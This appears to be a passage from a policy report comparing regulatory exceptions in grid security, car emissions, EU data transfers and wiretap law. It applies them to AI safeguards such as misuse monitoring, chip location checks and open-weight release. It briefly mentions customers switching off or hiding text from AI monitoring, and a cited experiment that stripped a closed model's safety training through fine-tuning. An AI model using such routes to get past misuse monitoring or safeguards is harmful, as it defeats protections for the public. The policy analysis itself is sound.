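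In June 2024, 329 exceptions were in force, according to NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Wide-Area Analysis of Technical Feasibility Exceptions* (2024). They covered 11,051 pieces of equipment at 94 companies, about a third of the companies that run the more important systems. Of the exceptions, 140 were to a rule that requires companies to limit failed logins or raise an alert about them, and 52 were to a rule that requires them to keep security logs for 90 days. Companies typically compensated by isolating networks, tightening firewalls, adding physical security and monitoring access more closely.

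NERC reports that the exceptions haven't harmed the grid's reliability and that security is comparable to strict compliance. That is encouraging, but outsiders can't verify it because the individual files are confidential. Three other figures suggest that the procedure was less strict in practice than on paper:

- Companies justified 294 of the 329 exceptions as "not technically possible" and only three by excessive cost. Some of the 294 may really have been about money, since a company can usually buy a newer device.
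- The regional bodies refused seven requests during the year, mostly for clerical reasons such as wrong equipment counts. In two cases the company itself decided that it didn't need an exception. NERC lists no refusal in which a reviewer concluded that the company could comply after all.
- At most four of the 329 exceptions had an end date. FERC had originally wanted a timetable for ending each exception, but the 2016 procedure made the date optional.

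That year, companies ended 44 exceptions, usually because they had replaced old equipment with devices that could comply, and the regional bodies approved 31 new ones.

NERC concluded that the paperwork was no longer worth the effort. In July 2024 it asked FERC to approve standards that replaced "where technically feasible" with "per system capability". Under the new wording, a company would decide for itself that its equipment couldn't do what a rule required. It would keep a record to show auditors if they asked, but nobody would approve the exceptions or count them.

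In March 2026 FERC accepted the wording but objected to the lack of oversight. In its order, *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), FERC found that NERC's standards didn't expressly require companies to use a substitute. Only NERC's petition and comments to FERC mentioned one. FERC therefore told NERC to write clear criteria that include this duty, and to make companies report each exception and the reason for it. NERC must also send FERC anonymous totals every year. Companies no longer need advance approval.

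The new standards will probably become mandatory in mid-2028, but companies may adopt them earlier. ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies, reported in its *CMEP Monthly Update Letter September 2026* (2026) that the industry was still sending in questions about the new wording.

### Who decides what is feasible

The table compares how the three laws settle the question. The last column describes the grid rules after the change.

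| | EU marking duty | UK scanning power | Grid, old procedure | Grid, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The provider; a regulator may disagree later | The government sets the standard; Ofcom or its appointee accredits the tool | A regional body | The company; an auditor may disagree later |
| On what evidence | Whatever the provider can show when asked | An audit of the tool and a skilled person's report | A signed request, with an inspection if needed | The company's records and its report |
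| Compared with what | The generally acknowledged state of the art | Published standards of accuracy | Mostly the equipment the company already has | The equipment the company already has |
| When the excuse ends | When the state of the art improves | When a tool passes and Ofcom issues a notice | On an end date, if there is one, or when the company can comply | When the equipment can comply |
| What the public learns | Nothing, unless a regulator acts | The standards, the guidance and a yearly report | Yearly totals | Yearly totals at most |

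The EU clause has an advantage over the grid rules because it measures providers against the state of the art. If one provider invents a reliable mark for short text, the others will eventually have to match it. Under the grid rules, a power company whose old controller can't lock out intruders may keep its exception for as long as it keeps the controller, even if every new controller on the market can lock them out. The "practicable" wording in the Chip Security Act can't adapt to new techniques either, because it refers to those available on a single date.

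The old grid procedure was better at producing evidence because someone outside the company reviewed its reason and proposed substitute before granting an exception. An AI law could combine this outside review with the EU's test and the UK's yearly public report.

### An exception for zero data retention

Suppose a law required providers of the most capable models to store prompts and outputs for 30 days and search them for misuse, but allowed exceptions under a procedure like NERC's. Larkfield, the invented company from the previous section, wants an exception for its ZDR customers. Its monitoring caught 17 of 20 mock hacking campaigns on its own service but only 6 of 20 under ZDR.

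Larkfield first has to state its reason. It can't honestly call storage technically impossible, because it stores other customers' text. It could cite a conflict with another law for a hospital whose privacy duties forbid transferring patient records. A games company that only prefers ZDR has no such conflict, so Larkfield would have to store the company's text or stop supplying it with the model.

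NERC lets a company make one request for many devices if the reason and the substitute are the same for all of them. The average exception in 2024 covered about 34 devices. Larkfield could similarly file one request for 300 hospitals instead of a separate one for each.

As a substitute, Larkfield offers to search the text in each hospital's own storage, much as OpenAI's Private Safety Processing does. It also offers to suspend any hospital that doesn't respond to a serious alert within 24 hours. In a new test, this system catches 15 of 20 campaigns. That looks close to 17, but 20 campaigns are too few to be sure.

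The regulator therefore asks for 200 campaigns in each setting. Larkfield's own service catches 170 and the substitute catches 150. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance, so the substitute is almost certainly weaker. Whether it is still "comparable" depends on how large a gap the regulator will accept, which the regulator should decide before the test. Here the gap is ten percentage points, so if the regulator had allowed only five, Larkfield would fail and have to improve the software.

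If the improved version passes, the exception might last 12 months. It would end sooner if Larkfield released a much more capable model, because the test results might no longer apply. NERC allows 60 days to report a change, which would be too slow here because a new model could reach every hospital on the day of its release. The regulator could publish the number of customers covered, their share of all requests and the test results without naming any hospital.

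The comparison with the grid is imperfect because a ZDR customer may itself be misusing the model, and would then want the compensating measures to fail. A power company wants its measures to work, since it suffers when hackers get into its substation. Larkfield's regulator would therefore have to test the substitute against a customer who tries to switch it off or hide text from it, which NERC's auditors seldom need to consider.

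### Do exceptions reward the wrong designs?

An exception can make it profitable to build a system that can't obey the rule. Suppose full monitoring costs Larkfield €4 million a year. If the regulator accepts a substitute that costs €500,000, Larkfield saves €3.5 million by moving its customers to ZDR, while a rival that keeps its records pays the full €4 million. If the regulator accepts only a substitute that costs €3.8 million, the saving falls to €200,000. A strict test of the substitute is therefore the best protection against such avoidance.

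The grid's record partly supports this worry. Exceptions have outlasted the first generation of old equipment, and the Edison Electric Institute, which represents US power companies, told FERC that some emerging technologies would need them too. The new wording also allows exceptions to six requirements that previously had none. In NERC's western region, the number of exceptions rose from 98 to 112 in a year, mainly because one company obtained several while dealing with an open enforcement case. A company could thus resolve part of an enforcement case by obtaining exceptions.

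However, companies mostly ended their exceptions by buying equipment that could comply, which suggests they weren't trying to avoid the rules. NERC also attributes a large earlier fall in exceptions to a rewrite of the standards, so some exceptions had probably resulted from poorly drafted rules. The published totals don't show whether companies bought incapable devices when capable ones were on sale, so they can't establish whether companies were avoiding the rules.

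A law could excuse equipment that was already in use when the rule took effect and require a better reason for anything the company chose later. A power company that installed a controller in 1998 deserves more leniency than one that bought the same type last year to save $200. FERC has taken a small step in this direction by letting NERC collect less detail about old exceptions than about new ones.

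Companies also have good reasons for choosing designs that are hard to monitor, above all to protect their users' privacy. A regulator that treated every such design as an attempt to escape the rules would penalise companies that chose one for those reasons. Motives are also hard to prove, so it makes more sense for the regulator to assess how much protection remains.

That test works for ZDR, where a company can offer a substitute and somebody can measure it. It fails for a duty to monitor downloaded weights, because nobody can find the copies and no substitute comes close to monitoring them. Excusing the developer from that duty would be a waiver. Legislators might still grant one because they value open models, but they should do so by a public vote rather than let a regulator grant it in a confidential file.

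## Laws that force the technology, withhold permission or move the duty

An exception leaves the required control missing, which may be unacceptable if the harm could be severe. Legislators can instead set a deadline for industry to develop the control, forbid the activity until the control exists, or give the duty to another company that can perform it. US car-pollution law, EU data protection law and the US wiretap law each used one of these approaches.

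### Limits that no car could meet

In the 1960s, federal limits on car exhaust required only what existing technology could achieve. Progress was slow, according to *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a D.C. Circuit ruling on a later, much stricter law. The US health secretary complained in 1967 that the technology "tended to meander along" until regulation pulled it forward. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case.

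Congress then passed a technology-forcing law. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, cars from the 1975 model year had to emit at least 90% less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide than the 1970 rules allowed. No maker knew how to build such a car for the mass market. The law therefore let the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) postpone the limits once, for a year, if four conditions held:

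- the delay was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare;
- the maker had tried in good faith to comply;
- the maker had established that the technology would not be available in time;
- a study by the National Academy of Sciences and other evidence did not indicate otherwise.

Five companies applied in spring 1972, and EPA head William Ruckelshaus refused them all. Carmakers and their suppliers had tested 500 vehicles. Only one had met both limits, and none had done so after 50,000 miles, the distance for which the law required a car to stay clean. The EPA filled the gap with a prediction:

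emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

The result depended heavily on the last number. For Ford's hydrocarbon emissions, the EPA used an average of 0.80, which meant the cars would get cleaner with age. The National Academy had used 2.5. For a car that emits 0.30 grams per mile at 4,000 miles, the EPA's factor gives 0.24 at 50,000 miles, well below the limit of 0.41, while the Academy's gives 0.75.

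### Who had to prove what

Four of the companies challenged the refusal, and the court divided the burden of proof according to who held the information. The carmakers had the test results, so they first had to show that their cars failed. The EPA then had to show that its prediction was reliable, because only the EPA could explain how it had made the prediction. The court found too many unexplained assumptions. For example, the EPA's prediction for General Motors combined emissions from GM engines with the performance of converters tested mainly on Fords.

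The judges also compared the harm that each of the two possible mistakes would do. An EPA official had argued that a wrong refusal was easier to correct, since the agency could relax the limits later if nobody met them. The court replied that a late change would hurt the company that had worked hardest. Ford seemed to be ahead of GM, and cleaner cars drove worse. If the EPA kept the limits until Ford had prepared its factories and then relaxed them for GM, Ford would be left selling the less attractive cars.

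The court also did not believe that the EPA would ever shut down an industry on which one in seven American jobs depended. The Academy expected a one-year delay to add little pollution. The D.C. Circuit therefore sent the case back in February 1973 and said that a limited safety valve makes it easier to keep a strict rule.

Ruckelshaus granted the delay in April but set interim limits. According to the US Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), the limits for California would in effect require catalytic converters, which turn exhaust pollutants into less harmful gases, on all new passenger cars shipped there. California bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, so carmakers could learn to mass-produce converters before they needed them everywhere. The interim limits for the other states were about half the 1974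 limits.

### How the converters arrived

Converters spread well beyond California in their first year, although Ruckelshaus had expected most models elsewhere not to need them. According to Dexter's *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (1979), GM fitted them to all its 1975 models, even small cars that could have met the limits without them. Chrysler had to fit them to 75% of its cars, Ford put them on 70%, and American Motors put them on a third. GM had told Congress that the device would save enough fuel to cover its $150 price.

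But the EPA and Congress postponed the original limits several more times, and new cars met the amended limits only in 1981, six years late. Congress also raised the planned limit for a third pollutant, nitrogen oxides, from 0.4 grams per mile to 1. Yet in 1976 a Volvo sold with a more advanced converter already met all the original limits, which American makers were still opposing as impossible.

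Regulators could often check such claims because other companies wanted to prove them wrong. In March 1964 the carmakers told California they needed until the 1967 model year to fit exhaust controls. In June the state approved four devices, three of them catalytic converters from independent suppliers. By August the carmakers had found that they could meet the 1966 model year with their own devices.

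Something similar happened in 1972, when Engelhard, a converter maker, announced that its device had met the 1975 limits over 50,000 miles. Ford objected that Engelhard had used unusually clean fuel and oil and had not followed the official driving cycle. Engelhard's officials later said that Chrysler had dropped the company as a supplier to punish it for speaking out, which Chrysler denied. The EPA's hearings made such disputes public. The hearings were especially valuable because the settlement of the 1969 case had barred carmakers from sharing their research, which created what Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* calls an information vacuum.

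### Could a law force safer chips or open models?

The history suggests several conditions for success, which AI chips meet better than open-weight models do.

| Condition | Cars in the 1970s | AI chips | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few makers, within the law's reach | Yes, since all wanted American buyers | Yes, for the leading US designers | Only partly, since the best developers are in China |
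| A measurable target | Grams per mile | Yes for location; hardly for resistance to a foreign government | Only for attacks that testers already know |
| A technology to build on | Converters used in industry | Timed replies for location; only designs for shut-off | Data filtering, for some dangers |
| A credible penalty | Weak, since nobody would close the industry | Refusal of an export licence | Refusal of permission to release |
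| A safety valve | A year's delay, with California first | A delay, or a start with a few countries | A delay, but only before release |

Location checks are the best candidate for a law that forces the technology. Congress could require that, from 2029, 95% of exported chips confirm their country every week with a signed, timed reply. It could start with exports to the countries that smugglers use most, as Ruckelshaus started with California. The Chip Security Act would require much less, because its basic requirement covers only techniques that are feasible on the day it becomes law.

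Nvidia would have to hand over its test results if it asked for a delay, and the Commerce Department would have to justify its prediction if it refused. Commerce should also hear from companies that sell location technology, though they have as much reason to exaggerate as Engelhard had. To avoid punishing a chipmaker that was ready on time, the law could charge its rivals a fee for every chip they exported without the control during the delay.

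Refusing an export licence for one type of chip is a more believable threat than closing the car industry. But American companies would lose sales, and a government that wants the world to use American chips might hesitate to refuse one. A deadline for tamper-resistant shut-off would be riskier, because nobody has built such a control and engineers have no agreed way to measure how much an attack would cost.

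Unlike the exhaust gas that a converter has to clean, attacks on open-weight models keep changing as attackers invent new ways to remove safeguards. A model could withstand every attack in a test and fail against a new one a month after its release. The developer couldn't then recall the weights the way a carmaker can recall a faulty car. A technology-forcing law for open models would therefore work only if a regulator could also stop a release.

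### When no safeguard works, don't transfer

The EU allows companies to send personal data abroad only if the data stays protected. Many companies relied on standard contracts in which the foreign recipient promised to protect the data. In its Schrems II judgment of July 2020, the EU's highest court held that such a contract may not be enough, because it doesn't bind the recipient's government. The protection abroad must be "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU.

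The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up mainly of the EU's national privacy regulators, then worked out which additional measures could close the gap. The EDPB's *Recommendations 01/2020* (2021) points out that a US surveillance law obliges some companies to hand over data they hold, possibly including encryption keys. Whether a transfer can go ahead depends largely on who can read the data:

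- A German company stores encrypted backups with an American cloud provider and keeps the only keys. This works, because the US government would get only unreadable files.
- A company splits its data between processors in different countries so that neither can reconstruct it. This works if the two governments don't combine the parts.
- A company has an American cloud provider process readable customer records. The Board identified no effective measure here, because the provider needs the same readable data that the surveillance law can demand.

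The Board concluded that a company that can't ensure equivalent protection "must not transfer the personal data". In the terms used for AI safeguards, the law required prevention, but the provider's contract was only a promise.

Businesses had strongly objected to the Board's 2020 draft. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2020) said the draft made some ordinary transfers "completely impossible", such as those to a foreign subsidiary that has to read the data. The Dutch government's cloud purchasers, SLM Hyperscalers NL (2020), wanted the cloud providers to bear the burden of compliance. The campaign group noyb, which was behind the court case, replied that stopping an unprotected transfer was mandatory.

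The final version was more flexible. It let a company proceed without additional measures if the company could document that it had no reason to believe the problematic law would be applied to its data in practice, according to a comparison of the two texts by datenrecht (2021).

According to a law-firm note on Mondaq, regulators announced no grace period and noyb filed 101 complaints across Europe. The number of complaints suggests that many companies had kept transferring data to the US. In July 2023 the EU decided that US companies certified under the new EU-US Data Privacy Framework protected data adequately. This political decision reopened a legal route for transfers, although engineers had found no way to process readable data out of the US government's reach. A ban on something companies do every day needs either determined enforcement or a workable alternative, and the transfer ban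 had too little of both.

### Withholding permission to release a model

The Board's reasoning also applies to an open-weight model with dangerous abilities. Users need readable weights to run the model, so the developer can't keep the equivalent of the encryption key. The licence is a contract that a criminal will ignore. If the remaining safeguards won't last either, the corresponding rule would forbid the developer from releasing the weights.

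The case for refusal is stronger for weights than for data, because a company can stop transferring data later but can't take back a published model. The documented exception is also harder to apply to weights, since an exporter can investigate one recipient and its country's laws, whereas a developer would have to vouch for everyone who might download the file. But the Board could measure data protection against EU law, while there is no agreed limit on how dangerous an open model may be.

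The question became a public dispute in July 2026, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign.

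In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, chief executive Dario Amodei opposes a ban on open models as a category and calls those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He also opposes forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

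A mandatory test achieves little unless failing it has a consequence, and Amodei doesn't specify one. MacCarthy's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) proposes banning models that fail. This would turn the test into a system of permission, as the June 2026 licence requirement briefly did for two hosted models. MacCarthy says the government's voluntary review apparently leaves out open-weight models.

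Gomes also argues that testing an open model's safeguards isn't pointless just because users can remove them, since safeguards on closed models can be removed too. He cites an experiment in which researchers broke the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's customisation service for less than $0.20. But OpenAI could still inspect the training examples and close the account, so the experiment doesn't show that the two kinds of model are equally safe.

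Critics of Amodei worry about the cost and about who would set the threshold. David Sacks accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI", according to the headline of Kahn (2026), *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*. DMV offices license American drivers. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya accepts tests for models above a capability threshold, with smaller developers exempt, but doesn't want AI companies to set the threshold alone.

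The firm also notes that closed models broke into Hugging Face in July, while the commercial models the defenders used restricted the cyber abilities they needed. Lawyers and authorised security testers use local models for work that hosted models refuse or that must stay on site. These are good reasons to give known defenders access to a dangerous model, but they don't require the developer to give it to everyone.

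Mishcon de Reya thinks that keeping weights closed may delay the long-term outcome without changing it. The usefulness of a delay depends on the danger. A few months might let software companies fix the flaws that a hacking model can find. In biology, Amodei fears that attackers could quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defence would take years even in the best case. A regulator should therefore set a review date for each refusal and expect refusals over biological risks to last longer.

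If one country refuses permission, foreign developers can still publish. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because China would benefit too.

### A duty that follows the key

The 1994 Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) requires American telephone companies to build their networks so that the authorities can carry out lawful wiretaps. A company has to decrypt a call only if it provided the encryption and has the information needed to undo it.

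So a carrier that encrypts calls and stores the keys must decrypt them. The law doesn't require a carrier to do what it can't, so the duty doesn't apply when customers hold the only keys or install their own encryption. The law also exempts information services and private networks, and it gives US authorities no power to prohibit a service or feature.

CALEA preserved the wiretaps that carriers could already perform but left most of the harder questions about encryption unanswered, according to *Apple + CALEA*, an article in a Harvard law journal. A carrier can avoid the duty to decrypt by choosing a design in which it never holds the keys.

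An AI law that took the same approach would require a company to monitor only the text it can read and to shut down only the copies it runs. A company could again escape the monitoring duty by giving up its access to the text. To prevent that, legislators would have to find someone else who still has a control point.

### What hosts, clouds and chipmakers can see

Several proposals would give duties to the companies that distribute models or supply the computing power.

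| Who gets the duty | What it can see | What it can do | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-hosting site | Files, and the accounts that upload them | Remove files; check who downloads them | Foreign sites and private copies |
| Cloud company that runs the model | Accounts, prompts and outputs | Filter, keep records, suspend | Foreign clouds and customers' own machines |
| Cloud company that only rents out servers | The customer, the chips and the hours | Check identity; close the account | Misuse that looks like ordinary work, and foreign clouds |
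| Chipmaker | Buyers and, with new tools, rough locations | Refuse further sales | Chips already sold, and models that need no special chip |

MacCarthy would enforce a ban on a model through hosting sites and cloud companies. In his view, people who want the model would have to get it from a site such as Hugging Face or run it on servers from a company such as Amazon, and both are subject to US law. He answers the claim that a ban is unenforceable by pointing out that governments also ban guns and child abuse images, although some people break those laws. A ban would push the model into the criminal underworld, where ordinary companies wouldn't look for it.

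He is probably right about ordinary companies and the many users of the largest models who depend on rented servers. But "have to" is too strong, because anyone with a copy can share it privately.

Hosting sites would also find it hard to recognise every copy. Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes. A simple fingerprint won't match an altered copy, so the site would have to search for models with similar weights. Suppose 200 of the two million are altered copies of a banned model, and the search finds 95% of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other models. Staff would have to review about 2,190 models to remove 190. Ten copies would stay online, any one of which would be enough for an attacker.

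Mishcon de Reya considers control over computing power the only realistically enforceable option, because chips are scarce and traceable while software costs almost nothing to copy. This supports controls on training and on running the largest models, but Gomes points out that free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio already run compressed models on ordinary computers. He matches five threats from open models with measures in hardware, software, institutions and liability law, and finds that no one kind of measure covers every threat.

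None of these duties apply outside the country that imposes them. MacCarthy thinks the real enforcement problem is offshore servers and companies outside US jurisdiction. He proposes narrow, technical cooperation with China and requiring any model sold in the United States to pass the safety tests. The sales requirement gives foreign developers that want American customers a reason to comply, but it has little effect on someone who publishes weights for free and isn't seeking those customers.

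### Does restriction push use out of sight?

Gomes argues that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative may make matters worse, because users move to informal channels and foreign providers that nobody can audit. He cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey shows that some people evade bans, but it recorded employers' suspicions about staff who wanted a convenient tool. It doesn't show how many people obeyed the bans or whether total harm rose.

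Whether restriction helps depends on how well the supervision works. Imagine 100 people who want to use a model for attacks on a monitored cloud service that catches 60 of them, so 40 succeed. If the government bans the model and 30 of the 100 find an unsupervised copy, the ban has helped. If 50 find one, it has made things worse. If all the attacks are equally harmful, restriction reduces harm only when

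share who move to unsupervised copies < share whom monitoring misses

The argument is therefore a strong objection to closing a well-monitored service but a weak one to stopping the release of model weights, because monitoring catches almost nobody who runs a private copy.

The calculation leaves out the losses to harmless users, which are largest in poorer countries. Gomes cites a count of only 39 countries with public cloud data centres, 30 of which offer AI chips. Many governments can therefore use advanced AI on their own terms only by downloading it. He suggests pairing any restriction with subsidised access to monitored clouds. That would keep more users under supervision, though a government that distrusts foreign clouds might still refuse to use them.

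### Choosing a response

The right response depends on why a company can't comply and on how bad the harm could be. In the table, harm is severe if it could kill many people or if nobody could reverse it.

Regulators will often be unsure which row applies. The D.C. Circuit resolved its doubts in the carmakers' favour because wrongly refusing them would have done more harm than a year's delay. For a model that might help someone start a pandemic, wrongly permitting release would do far more harm than wrongly refusing it, so by the same reasoning, the burden is on the developer to show that release is safe.

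| Why the company can't comply | If the harm is limited | If the harm could be severe | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The control is impossible in principle | Waive the duty openly, require disclosure, and give hosts the duties they can carry out | Withhold permission before release; if copies are already out, strengthen defences | No deadline can create the control, and nobody can recall the copies |
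| Nobody has built the control yet | Pay for research and set a review date | Set a deadline with one limited delay, and restrict the dangerous use until then | A deadline works if engineers have something to build on, but the danger exists in the meantime |
| Older equipment lacks the control | Require it in new equipment and let the old wear out | Require a compensating measure now and replacement by a fixed date; bar the old equipment from the riskiest uses | New sales shrink the uncontrolled share but leave the old equipment working |
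| The control conflicts with another duty | Allow a documented exception with a tested substitute | Have the legislature decide which duty gives way, and pause the activity if no substitute is good enough | Engineers can't settle a conflict between two laws |
| The control costs too much | Accept a cheaper measure that removes most of the risk | Enforce the rule, with public money if the benefit is public | The company can comply, so the dispute is about who should pay |
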